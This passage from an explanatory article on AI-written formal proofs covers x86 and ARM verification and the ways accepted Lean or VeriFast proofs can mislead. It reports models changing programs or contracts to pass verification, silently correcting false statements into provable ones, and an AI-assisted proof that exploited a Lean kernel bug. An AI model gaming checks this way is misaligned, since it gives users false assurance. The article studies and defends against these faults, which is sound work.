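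A harness can also allow inputs that the function was never meant to receive. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) gives the example of `crxDecodePlane`, a function in LibRaw, a library that decodes photographs from digital cameras. The function expects a pointer to a complete description of an image and uses it without checking, so a harness that calls it directly with anything else will crash it. The claim "no input crashes this harness" would then be false, and trying to prove it would lead to a patch for a function that had no fault in normal use.

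The harness therefore does the job of a precondition and can go wrong in the same two ways.

### The same kind of proof for x86 and ARM processors

Most people don't run these libraries on RISC-V, as Anthropic acknowledges, but on x86 or ARM processors, usually with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a simpler C library. At the end of October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 program that uses glibc. Leip (2026), who announced the proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first to cover such a program from start to finish.

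Much of the difficulty comes before the program's own code begins. A plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches `main`, its starting function, as one with musl on RISC-V. During this start-up, glibc compares two pieces of text with a function called `strcmp`:

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on Zellic's x86 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in `strcmp` | 14 | 316 |
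| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Points where it can return | 1 | 12 |

The x86 version is so long because programmers optimised it by hand for particular processors. When a program starts, glibc detects the processor and selects a suitable version. The proof therefore assumes the exact processor of Zellic's development machine. On a different processor, glibc might select instructions that the proof does not cover.

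Zellic's theorem covers the process from launch to exit, including start-up, memory allocation, input and output. Under the theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may also get stuck or crash during start-up, as long as it respects limits on what it writes before then. A program that crashed at start-up every time could therefore satisfy the theorem. Running a verified program once would show that it doesn't normally crash at start-up, but wouldn't prove that it never does.

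The work had taken about six weeks by then. It removes an important limit on the kind of machine, but other limits remain. The program still runs as a single thread, its libraries are built in instead of loaded at the start, and the proof assumes that requests to Linux for memory never fail. Zellic showed that its formal model, written in Lean, is good enough to prove a useful property of a complete program, but it did not repeat the proofs for the 123 libraries.

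In *AlphaProof Code*, Google researchers (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about 64-bit ARM machine code. Their agents verified parts of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app, without changing its code. They proved security properties specific to the protocol, including forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

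Specifying such properties requires knowing what the software is for, so a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The result has about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checks, and about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Some of those 26,000 lines describe the ARM processor and could be reused for other programs. The rest specify what Signal should guarantee, and somebody has to check that they are right.

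## Lean and VeriFast: accepted proofs that establish less than they seem to

A language model may get a proof accepted by changing the program or the statement. The proof may also rest mostly on a definition or an extra assumption, or the checker may have a bug.

### When the model edits the program

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, measured how often models change what they are supposed to verify. VeriFast is a program verifier for C that keeps track of which parts of memory a function may use. One example from the study adds a number to the end of a linked list:

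```c
node append_tail(node head, int val)
//@ requires llist(head);     (head starts a list without cycles)
//@ ensures llist(result);    (so does the result)
```

The precondition and postcondition together are the function's contract. VeriFast needs many other annotations, such as loop invariants, and this function has 34 lines of them for 16 lines of code. If a model replaced the whole body with `return head;`, the function would no longer add anything, but it would still return a list without cycles. VeriFast would accept it with hardly any annotations.

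In the study, three models had to make 303 functions verify. Each function came in three versions, with its contract in English, in VeriFast's language, or in VeriFast's language with extra details that the proof needs. The models were free to change both code and contract. The researchers compared all 2,727 results with the originals:

| | Program changed | Contract stronger | Contract weaker | Contract different in another way |
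|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.8% | 7.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Contract in English | 7.0% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| Formal contract | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Formal contract with details | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.6% |

Over half of the 246 changed programs had errors that stopped them compiling, such as invented header files, so they could not have passed verification. In the other hundred or so, the models had made more worrying changes, such as adding or deleting an `if` statement or using a different variable.

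Models that received a formal contract weakened it in only 2 of 1,818 cases. Nearly all the weaker contracts came from English descriptions, where the researchers often disagreed about whether the meaning had changed. A "stronger" contract isn't always safer, because the study counts preconditions and postconditions together, and a stronger precondition means the proof covers fewer inputs.

These figures don't show how often an accepted proof was misleading. Only 855 of the results passed verification, and Fan and colleagues don't report how many of those had a changed program or contract. They compared how often ten models succeeded with each of eight prompts, but they counted behaviour changes for each prompt only in a pilot with GPT-4o and 45 functions. The prompt they chose led to two behaviour changes in that pilot, too few to show how much the wording matters. All three models are now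 old.

Changes to the program are easy to detect because VeriFast's annotations are C comments. A simple tool can remove the comments and compare the remaining code with the original. Fan and colleagues warn that forbidding all changes would be too restrictive, because some programs can be verified only after an edit. In those cases, a developer could review just the edited lines.

### A premise that nothing satisfies

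A model can also leave the program unchanged and write a statement that is easier to prove than the one the user intended. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have long asked models to translate ordinary sentences into Lean. Like a mathematical theorem, a claim about a program has premises and a conclusion.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example that starts from a correct step. If x is a real number and 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the step wrong, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements. Kimina produced this:

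```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). But 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number satisfies the premise. An "if P, then Q" statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. Here P is never true, so the statement is vacuous, and Lean accepts a proof of it even though the value in its conclusion is wrong. Lean would also have accepted 52 or 1,000. When the step contained the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

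A contradictory precondition has the same effect on a proof about a program, which is why Kamran and colleagues checked theirs.

A machine can test for this fault by trying to prove that the premises contradict each other, or by looking for values that satisfy them all. But a false claim can become provable in other ways. In another example, the faulty step was

```
1/(n² + 5n + 4)  =  1/((n + 2)(n + 3))
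```

The right-hand side should be 1/((n + 1)(n + 4)). Qwen Plus made n a natural number, and Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so both sides are 0 for every n and the wrong equation is true. A test for contradictory premises would not catch this, because the theorem has none. When translating a false equation, Claude Opus 4.7 once added the equation itself as a premise, which reduced the theorem to "if P, then P".

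Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. To measure it, they had GPT-5.2 write a faulty version of each of 12,784 correct steps, then had eight models translate both versions. A separate prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If it proved the translation of a faulty step, the translation almost certainly no longer contained the error.

All four models trained specially for this work silently corrected many errors. Goedel was the best of them at turning correct steps into provable statements, but on the three harder sets of problems it was also the most likely to make faulty steps provable. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The four general-purpose models silently corrected errors less often, probably in part because their prompt told them not to.

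The method can't detect every unfaithful translation. A model that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every faulty one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. It wrote only statements, not proofs, so "compiles" here means only that Lean accepted the statement as well formed.

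Of the agent's statements, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% also passed a check for faithfulness. That check required two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give the translation at least 9 out of 10. Three people then reviewed the 67 statements that compiled but failed the check, and the majority judged 54 of them wrong.

In one case, the agent had to state that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the agent left out this assumption. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that isn't invertible as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every premise but doesn't contain the identity, so the statement is false. In another case, the agent replaced a condition about every loop in a region with one that is always true.

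Lean's error messages caused much of the gap, because they help a model write valid Lean but contain no information about what the user meant. With this feedback as the only tool, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed the faithfulness check rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the check therefore grew from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. Two newer models reviewed the 54 translations GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real translation errors in only four. This review wasn't fully independent, since Opus 5.5 took part in it, and nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models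 may have seen them in training.

As with Farrag's judges, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections when errors are rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of right ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of its rejections are real errors if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% if 1% are wrong.

Proving a theorem in Lean also doesn't necessarily confirm somebody's written proof of it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that a model can turn a written argument into a different one that Lean accepts. They show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters to mathematicians who want to rely on the written argument, but it matters less for software, where a user needs to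 know that the program meets its specification and rarely cares how the proof works.

### Definitions and added axioms

A Lean theorem can look right and still depend on axioms that the reader hasn't seen. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary proofs use up to three standard axioms, but an author can add others. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including a special one that marks unfinished proofs.

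In Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, seven small files all build successfully, although only one is an honest proof of what it appears to prove. The faults in the other six fall into these groups:

| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The proof depends on an added axiom or is unfinished | The list of axioms |
| The proof never went through the kernel | Replaying the stored proof in a separate checker |
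| A number system, symbol or definition isn't what it seems | Reading the definitions |

An added axiom isn't always a fault, as Google's zerocopy project shows, but somebody has to decide whether it is true.

The list of axioms can also change when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked 26 Lean files behind claims on its authors' website. After an update to Lean, eight theorems depended on one more standard axiom than before, because Lean now used a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. A rule that permits the three standard axioms would have ignored the change, while a rule that requires an unchanged list would have raised eight false alarms.

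No kernel can detect a wrong definition, because a proof that uses one may still be valid. Two checkers accept one of Sonny's files, which defines prime numbers without requiring them to be at least 2 and then proves that 1 is prime.

The definitions behind a theorem can be too long to review quickly. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. Buzzard writes that the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that the system managed to prove it.

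That argument is reasonable for a complete classification, because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. It is a poor argument for most software, because weak properties, such as the absence of crashes, can remain provable when a definition is wrong. In proofs about programs, the definitions also include the formal model of the language or processor, which may differ from the real one.

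### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Everything so far assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

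Lean users can define data types that contain one another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel processes such a definition by building a simplified helper type. The helper type left out parts of the definition that the data didn't use, so the kernel never checked them. With a carefully built definition, a user could exploit this to prove `False`, the statement that is never true, and any other theorem then follows.

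Someone writing ordinary Lean could not trigger the bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads source files does check the missing pieces, so the proof had to include a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, and a corrected release is dated the same day.

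People who need more certainty can have a second kernel check the same proof, but the Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Nanoda's bug was unrelated to Lean's, and its developer had fixed it a week earlier. The disproof was built to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because it had copied that part of Lean's design.

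Independent checking therefore worked only for people with an up-to-date nanoda. Release notes from Lean describe a later case in which both nanoda and the official kernel accepted a false proof, while lean4lean was apparently unaffected. Separate kernels make a shared mistake less likely, but programmers implementing the same rules can still overlook the same case.

AI has made such bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin found another earlier in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared AI agents would exploit kernel bugs to avoid writing difficult proofs. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

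### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. Lean 4.35 includes four kernels besides the official one, and a single command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche is fast enough for everyday use and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

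The proof relies on the official kernel to check it and assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. It also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

When Levent Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

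Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because the compiled behavior of a function for cutting up text didn't match its logical definition. Lean's developers have fixed this bug as well.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote the code:

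| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Run Lean in an isolated environment |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Compare the proved statement with a trusted copy and list the axioms |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Replay the proof in other kernels |

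We can answer the last three by machine, although this sometimes takes a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

For the third question, Lean has a tool called comparator. A person supplies a trusted file containing the statement to be proved. Comparator builds the AI's proof in isolation, replays it in the kernel, and checks that the proved theorem is the one in the trusted file. This stops a model from quietly changing the statement, but comparator doesn't check whether the trusted file is right.

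Someone has to read the formal statement to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The definition uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The statement is too strong and therefore false, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would come to light. A statement that is too weak can be proved without exposing the mistake.

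Sometimes the mismatch is obvious on inspection. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume so.

### Restating a theorem in plain words

A learned check could help with the first question. One model would restate the Lean theorem in English and another would compare the restatement with the request, as in Amster and colleagues' test on Dafny programs. For the theorem about 3ˣ, a good restatement would begin "for every natural number x with 3ˣ = 5", and a reader might notice that no such number exists. Using two models reduced errors on the Dafny programs, except with the strongest judge.

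Zhang and colleagues' two judges provide some of the best evidence that models can compare statements with requests, although they compared the two texts directly. On 59 outputs from a different system, the judges and the compiler together agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. They also disagreed with one another fairly often, so some of the five mismatches may not be the judges' mistakes. Codex did much worse in the Verus-SpecGym experiment, where it accepted about a quarter of the wrong specifications.

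Artificial Wasteland tried this on real claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files. AI agents then compared each Lean statement with the website sentences describing it, which led to corrections to 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved. No kernel can detect this kind of error. But nobody measured how many overstatements the agents missed, and AI had also written the website.

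A restatement depends on the definitions behind it. If a file defines "prime" wrongly, a model that sees only the theorem may report that 1 is prime, or assume the usual meaning and miss the problem. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes cases that nobody can settle without further definitions, to test whether a judge recognises that it needs them. The translating model could also silently correct an error, as the models in FaithformBench did when translating in the other direction.

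Lean can sometimes reveal errors in the judge's grades. If two models translate the same request separately, Lean can try to prove that each statement implies the other. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, including 67 with different wording. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the search for a proof was limited. Among the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Lean proved nine pairs equivalent even though the judge, GPT-5.2, had given the two translations different grades, so at least one grade in each pair must have been wrong. A proof of equivalence still can't rule out a misreading that both models share.
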